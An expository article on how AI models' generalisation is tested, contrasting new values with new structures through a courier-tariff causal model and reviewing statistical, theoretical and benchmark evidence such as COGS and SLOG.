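# New Values and New Structures as Tests of How AI Models Generalise

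## New values, new combinations and new structures defined

Generalisation, in machine learning, is the ability to give correct answers on inputs that differ from the ones a model learned from. For decades researchers tested it by shuffling a pool of data, training a model on one part and testing it on the rest. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 400 papers on models that process text. It reports that scores on these random splits rose until they matched or passed human scores, while other studies kept finding that models with such scores failed when the test problems differed systematically from the training data. Many researchers now deliberately choose how the test problems differ from the training data.

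A tester can put new numbers, names or objects into a problem without changing how it works, or change how it works so that a method that used to succeed now gives a wrong answer. The new numbers need not be realistic, because a problem's rules may still determine the answer even when its values could never occur together. The price of a parcel can illustrate all of this.

A courier charges 4, plus 2 per kilogram, plus 5 if the parcel's volume exceeds 100 litres. A parcel of 30 kg and 120 litres costs 4 + 60 + 5 = 69. This is an example of a scenario, which is a situation with variables (here weight, volume and cost), values for those variables, and rules that connect them. A mechanism is a rule that determines one variable's value from the values of the variables it depends on. The structure of a scenario consists of its variables, the dependencies between them, and the mechanisms.

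### The scenario as a structural causal model

The formal version of a scenario is a structural causal model, which has one equation for each variable that depends on others. The parcel needs two:

- large = 1 if volume > 100, otherwise 0
- cost = 4 + 2 × weight + 5 × large

Weight and volume have no equation. Their values come from outside the model, and the equations then determine everything else. The equations also represent causation in only one direction. Paying more does not make a parcel heavier, even though the second line can be rearranged to calculate weight from cost. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, recounts that the geneticist Sewall Wright dealt with the same difficulty in the 1920s by drawing arrows from causes to effects beside the equations.

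In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) define each equation in such a model as a function on every combination of values that the other variables can take. They keep the likelihood of the outside values in a separate probability distribution. A combination with probability zero therefore still has a definite outcome, as long as each value is in the range the model allows for its variable.

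An intervention sets a variable directly, overriding its equation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill, whose flame normally depends on the gas level and the igniter. Someone could instead pour kerosene into the grill and light it with a match. This sets the flame directly, and the equation for how well the meat cooks still holds. Similarly, a clerk at the courier's counter might book the 120-litre parcel as not large, as a favour to the customer. In Pearl's notation this is do(large = 0). The constant 0 replaces the equation for "large", the volume stays at 120 litres, and the unchanged cost equation gives 64.

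The method relies on Pearl's explicit assumption that each mechanism is autonomous, so it stays the same when another one changes. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) distinguishes a hard intervention, which replaces a mechanism with a constant, from a soft one, which replaces it with a different mechanism that keeps at least one of the original's inputs.

### Changing the values

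A value change keeps the structure and replaces numbers, names or objects. The model's training data determine how unfamiliar the result is. Suppose a model learned the tariff from the courier's past invoices, which cover weights from 0.5 to 40 kg and volumes from 0.1 to 200 litres but include no parcel above 35 kg in a box larger than 100 litres.

| Weight | Volume | Cost | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
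| 30 kg | 120 litres | 69 | Nothing; this is the original |
| 12 kg | 120 litres | 33 | An ordinary new weight |
| 38 kg | 180 litres | 85 | Two familiar values that the invoices never show together |
| 1,400 kg | 180 litres | 2,809 | A weight far outside the usual range |
| 500 kg | 0.1 litres | 1,004 | A parcel that cannot exist |

The support of the training data is the set of inputs that can occur in them. It includes the 12 kg parcel but not the 1,400 kg one. A 1,400 kg parcel could exist, since a solid block of steel of the same volume weighs about as much. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) calls such an input out-of-support. The 38 kg parcel is a special case, which the paper calls out-of-combination, because the training data cover each value separately but not the pair. *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift* (2023) gives another example, in which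 a vision system sees a known object and a known background together for the first time.

New combinations can be easier than new extremes, but only if the form of the rule lets a model combine what it has learned about each part. Invoices for small heavy parcels show that 38 kg costs 80, and invoices for light bulky ones show that a large box costs 5 extra. Anyone who knows that the tariff adds the two charges can work out that a large 38 kg parcel costs 85. Netanyahu and colleagues prove that a model can extend to new combinations under certain conditions on the rule and the coverage of the data. They also warn that without further assumptions, a new combination may be as hard as any other input outside the support of the training data.

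The last row of the table is an unnatural combination, meaning that its values never occur together in nature or normal use, although the mechanisms still determine the outcome. A parcel that weighs half a tonne and has a volume of a tenth of a litre would have a density of 5,000 kg per litre, whereas osmium, the densest element, has less than 23. The tariff still gives 4 + 1,000 = 1,004, with no surcharge for size. Other combinations are possible but happen to be missing from the data. *SEDGE* (2026), a paper on generating data for unseen combinations, requires that a new combination have probability zero in the training data but a positive probability in the underlying population. The 38 kg parcel meets that condition, but an unnatural combination does not, because its probability is zero in the population too.

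A tester who wants only the combination to be unusual can choose 40 kg in a tenth of a litre, which costs 84. Each value appears on some invoice, but the two are impossible together.

In the real world, though, a mechanism connects the two inputs, because weight equals density times volume. Writing down 500 kg beside a tenth of a litre overrides that mechanism, just as the kerosene overrides the igniter. If the scenario is only the tariff, the impossible parcel does not change the structure, because every mechanism between the inputs and the cost still applies. If the problem also gave the density of the contents and required the solver to use it, the same numbers would contradict the problem's own rules and there would be no correct answer. So the tester has to decide what the scenario includes before calling a combination unnatural.

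### Changing the structure

A structure change adds, removes, reconnects or alters mechanisms. Let the courier replace the surcharge with a new rule, under which a large volume doubles the total:

- cost = (4 + 2 × weight) × (1 + large)

The parcel of 30 kg in 120 litres now costs 64 × 2 = 128. In Beretta's terms, the courier has made a soft intervention on the cost equation. The variables and arrows are unchanged, since weight and size still determine cost and volume still determines size, but the form of the dependence is new. A definition of structure therefore has to include the mechanisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a diagram of arrows contains strictly less information than the equations, since it leaves out the form of each rule.

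Other structure changes do alter the diagram. The courier could add a charge for distance, drop the surcharge, or make it depend on weight instead of volume. Tests on sentences similarly distinguish between a new word in a known construction (lexical generalisation) and a new construction (structural generalisation).

A new rule can leave some answers unchanged. The old and new tariffs give the same price for every parcel below the 100-litre threshold, and for a half-kilogram parcel in a large box, which costs 10 under both. If the courier applied the surcharge of 5 to weights above 25 kg, the 30 kg parcel would cost 69, as it did at the start. A tester who changes the structure must therefore pick values for which the old and new methods give different answers, or a solver who ignores the change will get full marks.

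### Changing only the wording

"A 120-litre box weighs 30 kg; what is the postage?" and "How much does it cost to send 30 kg in a box of 120 litres?" have the same values and mechanisms, and differ only in wording. Some apparent rewordings also change the problem. For example, giving the weight as 30,000 grams adds a mechanism, because the solver must convert units.

*A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning* (Stolfo, Jin and colleagues, 2022) separates these ingredients for arithmetic word problems. It divides a problem into its numbers and a template, which is the text with blanks where the numbers go. The template implies the arithmetic operations and also includes wording that has no bearing on them. In one example, Mark has 12 trees and plants 13 more. The operation is addition and the answer is 25, regardless of what the story is about.

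A tester can easily change the numbers alone, or change the wording alone by using another template that calls for the same operations. But a tester cannot change the operations in a written problem, such as from addition to subtraction, without also changing some of the wording. Stolfo and colleagues therefore measure how much a model's answers change when both the operations and the wording change, and how much they change when only the wording does. They compare the two results to judge the influence of the operations. Without the wording-only comparison, a study of new structures does not show whether its models reacted to the new operations or to the new wording.

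### Covariate shift and a changed rule

Statisticians describe much of this with probabilities. Let x be an input and y the answer. The training data have a distribution of inputs, p(x), and a probability of each answer given the input, p(y | x). Under covariate shift, an idea that *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) credits to Shimodaira, p(x) differs between training and test while p(y | x) stays the same. A value change corresponds to covariate shift because the test uses different parcels with the same tariff.

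A structure change corresponds to a change in the rule, p(y | x). Hupkes and colleagues call this label shift, and other authors call it concept shift. For example, the same parcel cost 69 under the old tariff and costs 128 under the new one. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software and praise for mascara. They call it full shift when both the inputs and the rule change.

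The correspondence is looser for a language model that receives its problem as a written prompt. Hupkes and colleagues observe that if the same input has one correct answer in training and another in the test, it is unclear what a good model should do. The usual remedy is to add the missing information to the input, by naming the domain or describing the task. A tester does this by writing the doubling rule into the question. The input is then a new text, and the correct answer to that text has not changed, so a structure change in the scenario is formally a covariate shift in the prompts. Similarly, raising the tariff's rate from 2 to 3 per kilogram changes a mechanism for a model that has only seen invoices, but in a word problem that states the rate, it replaces one given number with another, which is a value change.

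*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the training data leave p(y | x) arbitrary outside the support. For example, a second tariff might charge 2 per kilogram up to 50 kg and 3 for each kilogram beyond that. It would fit every past invoice as well as the real tariff does, but give a different price for the 1,400 kg block of steel. Someone who has only the invoices cannot say whether the rule "stayed the same" for that block, because the invoices do not determine what the rule was at that weight. Chen and Xia repair the statistical definition by pairing test inputs with training inputs, mostly nearby ones, and comparing answers across the pairs. This gives a well-defined measure of shift, but it does not determine the correct price for the steel.

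Value change is defined by mechanisms rather than by p(y | x) because a mechanism still determines y when x lies outside the support of the distribution. This matters most for unnatural combinations, which lie outside any support that real parcels could produce. Pearl argues more generally that a distribution does not determine how it would differ if outside conditions changed; that knowledge has to come from causal assumptions. For a test to have a correct answer, the problem must therefore state the mechanism or rely on one that the model can fairly be expected to have learned.

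### The steps of a solution

Stolfo and colleagues sketch how a person might solve a word problem: first abstract the operations from the text, then apply them to the numbers. They offer this as a reasonable hypothesis and do not claim to know how people reason. Their notation adds a detail, since each operation carries the positions of the numbers it applies to. Treating that pairing as a step of its own, and adding one step at each end, gives five:

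1. Reading: taking in the words and numbers. A solver who reads 120 litres as 12 misses the surcharge and answers 64.
2. Formulation: working out which operations the problem calls for. A solver who overlooks the rule about volume also answers 64.
3. Binding: attaching each value to the right variable. With 120 as the weight and 30 as the volume, the answer is 244.
4. Execution: carrying out the operations. A slip in adding 4, 60 and 5 might give 79.
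5. Reporting: stating the result. A solver can reach 69 and then write 96, or hand in the weight charge of 60 as if it were the total.

A tester often cannot tell from a wrong total which step failed, as the two routes to 64 show, yet different failures need different remedies. A calculator would fix the slip in addition but would not help a solver who adds 5 when the courier now doubles. The failed step also affects what the tester can conclude about generalisation. A new weight leaves the formulation unchanged but requires new binding and execution, whereas the doubling rule requires a new formulation. The doubling rule also involves a larger multiplication, so a model may set up 64 × 2 correctly and then get the product wrong. That model has handled the new structure, but a tester who sees only the final answer would record that it had not.

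## What success or failure on each test can show

Testing a model on both new values and new structures gives two accuracy gaps, each equal to the model's accuracy on the original problems minus its accuracy on the changed ones, in percentage points. A model is robust to a change if the gap is near zero and fragile if the gap is large. Each of the four possible combinations of results suggests a diagnosis, but at least one other explanation would produce the same scores.

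| New values | New structure | Natural diagnosis | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Robust | The model works out each problem afresh | The training data already contained the "new" structures |
| Robust | Fragile | The model repeats a template | The changed problems are harder |
| Fragile | Robust | Formulation is sound, execution is weak | The model misreads unfamiliar numbers or names |
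| Fragile | Fragile | The model memorised particular problems | A single weakness, such as poor arithmetic, lowers both scores |

Robustness to both changes is good evidence of generalisation only if the structures were new to the model. Testers often cannot check this because they have no access to the training data. Hupkes and colleagues call such cases "assumed shift" in their review.

A model could handle new structures but fail on new values if it chooses the right operations and then makes mistakes carrying them out. This might happen, for example, when a parcel weighs 1,437 kg instead of 3 kg.

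Models can also fail for reasons other than arithmetic. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) reports that swapping characters' names or rewriting "$5" as "5 dollars" led three language models to change their answers on 28.8% to 45.1% of problems, and that new number formats had a larger effect than new names. The calculation is the same in both versions, so the models more likely went wrong in reading the problem. *MemoReason* (2026) compares questions about real documents with structurally identical questions about invented ones. Accuracy fell by up to 15.7% on the invented versions, but the models rarely gave the real-world answer by mistake, so something other than reciting known facts caused the drop. The paper does not establish what it was.

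If a model does poorly on both tests, a tester should first suspect that the new values caused both failures. A new structure usually comes with new numbers, so a model that cannot handle new numbers will fail the structure test even if it understands the structure. Using small, familiar numbers in the structure test reduces this problem.

### Template use or harder problems

A model that handles new values but not new structures seems to recognise a problem and repeat the usual method. But the changed problems are often harder as well, with more steps, bigger numbers or longer texts. Suppose a model always picks the right operations but makes a mistake in 2% of its steps. It will solve about 94% of three-step problems and 87% of seven-step ones, a gap of 7 points, even though it isn't just repeating the usual method.

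*REASONING GYM* (2025) presents a collection of programs that generate reasoning tasks at adjustable difficulty. On hard settings, the score of OpenAI's o3-mini was lower than on easy ones by 71.9% for code and 33.8% for graphs. *REASONING GYM* suggests that models may be learning solution templates. But the easy and hard problems came from the same generators, and the increase in difficulty explains the drop at least as well.

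*RE-IMAGINE* (2025) counts the operations, or steps, in each problem's solution. Models did significantly worse on heavily altered three-step problems than on original seven-step problems. The number of steps therefore cannot explain the whole drop, although one unusual step may be harder than several routine ones.

Wrong answers can also help distinguish between the explanations. A model that repeats the old tariff will answer 69 where the doubling rule gives 128, whereas a model that fails because the problem is hard should give varied wrong answers. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested 11 models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants whose small changes altered the correct answer. The best models were almost perfect on the originals and much worse on the variants. Many of the errors were the standard solution to the original puzzle, which difficulty alone would not predict.

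A dispute about OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4 concerned the same question. The task was to complete analogies between strings of letters. For example, if a b c d becomes a b c e, then i j k l should become i j k m. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, shuffled the alphabet. In a version that begins x y l k w b f z t n, the string x y l k becomes x y l w, so b f z t should become b f z n. People still did well, but GPT-3 failed on most types of problem. Hodel and West concluded that GPT-3 succeeds only on simple problems that its training data probably contained.

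In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count along a list, which language models were known to do badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it used the code to look up the letters' positions, without being told to, and matched the human participants' accuracy. GPT-4 without code did significantly worse. This suggests that GPT-4 without code had formulated the analogy correctly but failed to carry it out.

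Part of the improvement may come from written reasoning rather than the ability to count. The researchers told the version without code to give only its answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning first.

### Correcting the structure gap for difficulty

A tester who cannot remove the extra difficulty can estimate how much it lowers the model's score and subtract that from the total drop. This takes two sets of control problems, both with structures unfamiliar to the model. One set is as hard as the original problems and the other is as hard as the changed ones. Because the two sets are equally unfamiliar, the difference between their scores estimates the effect of difficulty alone.

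- structure gap = accuracy on originals − accuracy on changed problems
- difficulty gap = accuracy on easier controls − accuracy on harder controls
- corrected gap = structure gap − difficulty gap

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Here it is with invented numbers:

| | Easier set | Harder set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar originals and their changed versions | 92% | 58% | 34 points |
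| Unfamiliar controls | 80% | 62% | 18 points |

The corrected gap is 34 − 18 = 16 points, which can also be written as (92 − 80) + (62 − 58) = 12 + 4. In this example, most of the gap (12 points) arises because familiarity raises the score on the originals. The other 4 points arise because familiarity lowers the score on the changed problems, which resemble something the model knows and may lead it to use the wrong method.

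The method assumes that, if familiarity had no effect, extra difficulty would lower the scores in both rows by the same number of points. Economists call this assumption parallel trends, and *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) reviews the reasons to doubt it. Difficulty can affect two kinds of task differently. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), researchers inserted errors into a model's written reasoning and measured how often the errors carried through to the answer. Moving from easy to hard problems raised that rate by 60.6 points for numerical errors and 12.1 points for errors in text. This is a reason to match the controls to the changed problems on more than overall difficulty, although the experiment did not test generalisation.

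The result can also depend on the scale used to measure the drop. Suppose accuracy falls from 95% to 75% in the familiar row and from 60% to 40% in the control row. Both lose 20 points, so the corrected gap is zero. But the odds of a correct answer fall by a factor of more than six in the familiar row (from 19 to 3) and by a factor of 2.25 in the control row (from 1.5 to 0.67), so on the odds scale the structure change did extra damage.

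Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, prove that the parallel trends assumption holds on every such scale essentially only under strict conditions, which random assignment satisfies. Researchers who train their own model can meet these conditions by randomly choosing which structures go into the training data, but a tester who receives a finished model cannot.

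Matching the two structures for difficulty is also hard. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) uses item response theory, which estimates each problem's difficulty from which models solve it. If all those models find a structure hard because it is unfamiliar, the estimate will count that unfamiliarity as difficulty, and correcting for difficulty will remove the effect the tester wants to measure. Difficulty ratings from people, or from models trained equally on both structures, would avoid this.

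### Models that can only add

As the courier's tariff showed, whether a model can handle a new combination of familiar values depends on the form of the rule. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, work out the limits for kernel models. A kernel model compares a new input x with each training example and adds up the results:

- f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ)

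K measures how similar two inputs are, and training sets the weights a₁ to aₙ. Some neural networks, such as very wide ones, behave almost like kernel models. Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that similarity depends only on how many components two inputs share. A heavy, large parcel is then as similar to a heavy, small one as it is to a light, large one.

They prove that such a model is conjunction-wise additive. It assigns a value to each component and to each combination of components (a conjunction) that occurred in training, and its answer is the sum of the values that apply. For a weight w and a size s that occurred together in training, the answer is f₁(w) + f₂(s) + f₁₂(w, s). The last term lets the model fit any training data. For a new pair, that term is missing, so the answer is f₁(w) + f₂(s).

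Suppose the model knows three of the courier's prices and fits them using only the separate values for weight and size:

| Parcel | Surcharge of 5 | Doubling rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kg, small (known) | 24 | 24 |
| 30 kg, small (known) | 64 | 64 |
| 10 kg, large (known) | 29 | 48 |
| 30 kg, large: the model's answer | 64 + 5 = 69 | 64 + 24 = 88 |
| 30 kg, large: the correct price | 69 | 128 |

Under the doubling rule, a large box adds 24 to the price of a 10 kg parcel and 64 to the price of a 30 kg one. The effect of size depends on weight, so no single value for "large" fits both parcels. By the same reasoning, these models can extend subtraction and rankings to new pairs, but not multiplication or the rule "exactly one of the two is true".

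When there are three components, the model can sometimes follow a rule that depends on context. For example, the courier might charge by weight for parcels sent by road and by volume for parcels sent by air. The model can store a price for each weight paired with road and each volume paired with air. It can then price a road parcel whose weight and volume never occurred together, if its training data paired that weight with road.

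The model fails when the pairing of context and value is new. Suppose vans charge 2 per kilogram, as road does, and jets charge by volume, as air does, but no van or jet invoice lists a parcel of 5 kg or 30 kg. If two parcels of these weights have the same volume, the heavier one should cost 50 more by van and nothing more by jet. The model has no values that link these weights to vans or jets, so it must add the same amount for the extra weight in both cases. A person who noticed that vans charge like road and jets like air would get both right.

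Lippl and Stachenfeld also find that models can fail on rules they could represent. In a memorisation leak, the model stores part of each training answer in a term specific to that pair of inputs, and loses that part on new pairs. In one example, a model that learned to add numbers from pairs containing a zero gives only two-thirds of the correct sum on new pairs, so 3 + 4 comes out as about 4.7. A tester who only marks answers right or wrong would miss that the model had learned most of the rule. Models can also fail because of shortcut bias. In the hardest version of the context task, the context alone predicted the answer for two-thirds of the training examples. Several kinds of image-recognition network relied on this shortcut and scored below chance on the new combinations.

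Additive models can still handle some new combinations. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) prove in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* that a linear model can correctly combine certain features that each appeared only once in training. They also trained networks to add three handwritten digits. A network that processed each digit separately before combining them was accurate on new triples, while one that took in all three images together did much worse.

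Other networks can exceed the additive limit because they change their internal representations as they learn. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained some of these networks to judge whether two items belong to the same hidden group. After learning that A matches B and B matches C, the networks inferred that A matches C, which the kernel models cannot do. The limit therefore does not apply to all neural networks, and Lippl and Stachenfeld did not test large language models. Their theory still gives testers a reason to choose non-additive rules, because a model may need only a value for each part to succeed on an additive one.

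### Where the line between value and structure falls

A single equation can contain both of the courier's tariffs:

- cost = (1 − r) × (4 + 2 × weight + 5 × large) + r × (4 + 2 × weight) × (1 + large)

When r = 0 the surcharge applies, and when r = 1 the doubling rule applies. Changing the tariff now means changing the value of r. The same method works for any list of structures that the tester can write down in advance.

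Statisticians differ on how to model such a switch, though the choice affects the mathematics and not what the courier charges. *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (2016) adds it to the model as a random variable, so that one model covers all the conditions. *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* (2013) uses it as a parameter that specifies which probability distribution is in force and has no probability of its own.

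A single mechanism can also look like two. *Causal Modeling in Multi-Context Systems* (Rabel, Günther and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a quantity that depends on temperature only above freezing. The dependence appears in summer data but not in winter data, although the mechanism is the same all year. The paper uses two graphs for each context. The descriptive graph contains only the dependencies visible in that context's data, while the physical graph keeps a dependency unless there is evidence that the mechanism changed.

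Similarly, the courier might have a depot that handles only boxes under 100 litres, where volume never affects the price. A 120-litre box is an ordinary new value to the courier, but it requires a new formulation from a model trained on that depot's invoices, because the model has never needed a rule about volume.

The distinction between a new value and a new structure therefore depends on the description used, so the tester has to choose one before the test. To interpret the result, the tester also needs to know which operations the model has used before. If its training included both settings of r, switching between them is an ordinary value change. If r was always 0 in training, r = 1 requires a method the model has never used, regardless of the notation.

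A test that states the doubling rule in the prompt measures whether a model can follow a rule, not whether it has learned or could discover one. Even a correct statement of the rule may not help. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (Gangloff and Hůla, 2026) uses grid puzzles in which each rule is described by a code with a slot for a number. On certain new rules, a small network given the code solved 34.6% of puzzles, compared with 52.1% for a network given no information about the rules.

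### A limit from complexity theory

Wei (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization*, asks whether a model can learn structure from examples at all, and begins with two postulates:

- Compositional structure: a finite set of operations combines parts into wholes.
- Unbounded generalisation: the system must be correct on every new arrangement of those operations, however deeply they are nested.

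By Wei's definition, a system has structural generalisation if it correctly evaluates every expression that the operations can generate. This covers new arrangements of known mechanisms, but not a change to a mechanism itself, such as the courier's doubling rule.

A programmer could meet the definition by writing the rules into a compiler, so Wei asks what a system can learn from a finite set of examples. Wei compares two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹. Problems in TC⁰ can be solved by circuits that have a fixed number of layers and gates that can count. Problems in NC¹ may need circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. One of the hardest problems in NC¹ is working out whether a nested sentence, such as "both true and it is not the case that false", is true.

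Wei then applies a theorem about transformers, the type of network behind most language models. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) studies an idealised learner that picks a simple transformer fitting all the training examples up to some length. With a fixed set of tokens, this learner is guaranteed to generalise to longer inputs only on problems in TC⁰, even if it writes out its reasoning. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, as Wei assumes, it cannot master nested sentences of every length. It instead learns what Wei calls a mirage, a rule that may match the true one on all the shorter sentences but must go wrong on infinitely many longer ones.

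A TC⁰ function can reproduce any finite list of answers, so Wei concludes that no benchmark score can prove that a model has learned the rule. For the same reason, the theorem cannot explain a failure on a finite benchmark. On SLOG, a test that asks models to translate English sentences into logical formulas, transformers scored 40.6%, while systems that combine a neural network with hand-written rules scored 70.8%. Wei argues that the scores are not comparable, because the hybrid systems were given rules that the transformers had to learn. That argument is sound and does not depend on complexity theory. The further claim that the NC¹ barrier accounts for the difference does not follow, because SLOG's nesting stops at 12 levels and Wei lists as an open question which of SLOG's categories are NC¹-hard.

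The barrier also depends on the set of tokens being fixed. Kraus and colleagues prove that it disappears if the vocabulary grows with the problem. Each memory position has its own "signpost" token, and the model writes down every change of value. This lets the idealised learner simulate any computer program at lengths beyond its training. Wei objects that an unlimited vocabulary contradicts the first postulate. This objection seems weak because the signposts label positions in the working and add no new operations to the language. The theorem also does not cover a transformer that passes the evaluation to a program, as GPT-4 did with the shuffled alphabet.

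## Models trained on sentences with chosen gaps

A researcher who trains a model from scratch knows exactly what is new to it. If a program writes every training sentence and never starts one with a phrase like "the cake on the table", then a test sentence that starts that way is new to the model. Outsiders cannot see a commercial model's training data, so they cannot know what is new to it. Fine-tuning an existing model on chosen sentences does not help, because the model keeps what it learned before. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced words in the tests with words that were new to pretrained models. Accuracy fell sharply for the pretrained models but not for models trained from scratch.

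This control over the training data limits scale, so most of the models below are tiny by current standards, with vocabularies of only a few hundred words. Their scores are evidence about how a type of network learns from a given set of data, but they are a poor guide to what a current commercial model can do.

### COGS

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". They called this property systematicity. It is easy to explain if the mind stores a sentence as a relation with two places, because the same parts and rule produce both sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that this explanation does not apply to neural networks, since a network can learn one sentence without representing its parts.

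Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, tested whether networks at least behave systematically. The model must translate an English sentence into a logical form. "A cat smiled" becomes:

- cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁)

This means that x₁ is a cat and x₂ is an event in which x₁ smiles. The numbers are word positions counted from zero, so "cat" is x₁.

Kim and Linzen generated 24,155 training examples from a small grammar of English and left deliberate gaps, such as using "hedgehog" only as a subject. The test has 1,000 sentences for each of 21 kinds of gap. Eighteen kinds need lexical generalisation (a known word in a known structure where it has not appeared), and the other three need structural generalisation (known phrases combined into a new structure). The table gives a small transformer's accuracy on some of the 21 kinds.

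| Kind of gap | Training sentence | Test sentence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical: subject to object | A hedgehog ate the cake. | The baby liked the hedgehog. | 31% |
| Lexical: active to passive | The crocodile blessed William. | A muffin was blessed. | 99% |
| Structural: modifier in a new position | Noah ate the cake on the plate. | The cake on the table burned. | 0% |
| Structural: deeper nesting of phrases | Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table. | Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table on the floor. | 0% |
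| Structural: deeper nesting of clauses | Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced. | Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced. | 0% |

A lexical gap resembles a value change. A structural gap rearranges the sentence but does not change the rules of English, so neither kind of gap corresponds to the courier's new doubling rule.

The transformer scored 96% on new sentences that avoided the gaps in its training data and 35% on sentences that tested them. Its average over the 18 lexical kinds of gap was about 41%. Kim and Linzen then gave the models 100 training sentences for each held-out word instead of one. The lexical average rose to 73%, but the structural scores stayed at zero. A transformer with about five times as many parameters did no better than the original.

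### Slot filling and structure-aware parsers

Weißenhorn, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers*, argue that the lexical cases test very little. A model that has learned the logical form of "A baby liked the penguin" can replace "penguin" with "hedgehog" and be right. This is like pricing a new parcel by adding a known value for each part, which a conjunction-wise additive model can do. But no training sentence can serve as a template for "The cake on the table burned". The model has to attach "on the table" to "the cake" and then connect "burned" to "the cake" rather than to the nearer noun, "the table".

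The mix of cases also flatters the overall score. A model that solved every lexical case and no structural one would score 86%. Some later models came close to that profile, as Yao and Koller (2022), in *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models*, report:

| Model | Lexical | Modifier in new position | Nested clauses | Nested phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 91% | 0% | 0% | 12% |
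| T5 | 97% | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| LeAR | 99% | 93% | 100% | 99% |
| AM parser | 100% | 78% | 100% | 99% |

BART and T5, both pretrained on ordinary text, are sequence models, which write out the answer one symbol at a time. LeAR and the AM parser are structure-aware. The AM parser assigns each word a fragment of meaning and predicts a tree that links the fragments. Fixed operations then combine the fragments into the full logical form, so a correct tree gives the correct meaning wherever a phrase appears in the sentence.

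COGS always attaches a phrase to the noun just before it. The AM parser scored only 41% on nested phrases until Weißenhorn and colleagues gave it information about the distance between words.

Yao and Koller tested whether sentence length or logical notation, rather than structure, explains the failures of BART and T5. Length does not explain the modifier case, because its test sentences are no longer than the training sentences. Logical notation does not explain the failures either, because T5 also failed when it only had to label each word as a noun, verb and so on. It scored 4% or less on all three structural cases, while a table that gave each word its most common label scored at least 92%.

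This last comparison matters because the labelling task requires hardly any grasp of structure. For the nine-word sentence "The baby on a tray in the house screamed", T5 produced eleven labels, and the third was a verb, although the third word is "on". T5 seems to have reproduced the pattern of a typical training sentence.

BART's network contained the information needed for the right answer. Its encoder turns the sentence into vectors, and its decoder writes the answer. Yao and Koller trained a small classifier to recover who did what from the encoder's vectors. It succeeded on 82% of the modifier sentences, compared with 25% when they substituted random vectors. However, the classifier's training included sentences with the new structure. Without them it scored 0%, so it generalised no better than the decoder.

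T5 did much better when it only had to answer a question such as "What was burned?" by copying words from the sentence, scoring at least 95% on all three structural cases. It may have used a shortcut, since the answer is often everything to the left of the verb. It scored 16% and 22% on the two parts of a harder question set where such shortcuts fail.

### Symbols the model never had to write

COGS numbers its variables by word position, so deeper nesting requires numbers that appear in no training answer. A model might understand the sentence but be unable to write those numbers. Kim and Linzen reply that only 0.5% of the wrong answers on nested sentences had the right structure with wrong numbers, while 90.3% stopped too early. This reply is weaker than it looks, because a model that cannot write the next number cannot finish the structure either, and may well stop early. Moisio, Creutz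 and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, consider both nesting cases practically impossible for sequence models because of these unseen numbers.

The modifier case needs no new symbols but has a milder form of the same problem. In the training data, modified nouns always come late in the sentence, so the model never attaches a modifier to a low-numbered variable such as x₁. Moisio and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that weakened this link by adding filler words such as "um" and changing the word order. Accuracy rose from 0% to 20.5%, so the notation accounts for some of the failure, though lexical scores were often close to 100%.

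*Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) uses a programming language that mimics a transformer's operations to argue that transformers are capable of handling the structural cases. On this view, they fail because of what they learn from the examples.

### SLOG and SGET

*SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) expanded the three structural cases to 17 and removed some of the unfairness. It added 200 modified noun phrases to the training data as stand-alone items, so that modifiers no longer occurred only late in a sentence. It also stopped penalising answers that differed from the correct one only in how the variables were numbered. Even so, no transformer scored higher overall than the 40.6% that Wei discusses.

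The breakdown is more informative than the total. The training sentences attach modifiers only to direct objects, so every position in this table was new:

| Test sentence | Transformer from scratch | LLaMA | AM parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fish was given to a cat on the mat. | 95.5% | 98.2% | 93.6% |
| Emma gave a fish to a cat on the mat. | 22.9% | 75.5% | 100% |
| Emma gave a cat on the mat a fish. | 4.5% | 36.3% | 77.9% |
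| A cat on a mat ate a fish. | 0% | 28.9% | 57.6% |

The models could handle a new position alone, but they did worst when an extra noun came between the verb and the phrase it had to connect with. Given "A cat on the mat froze", they often treated the mat as what froze. Some errors fit a rule that attaches a modifier to the noun straight after the verb. That rule agrees with all the full training sentences but gives the wrong answer for "Emma gave a fish to a cat on the mat".

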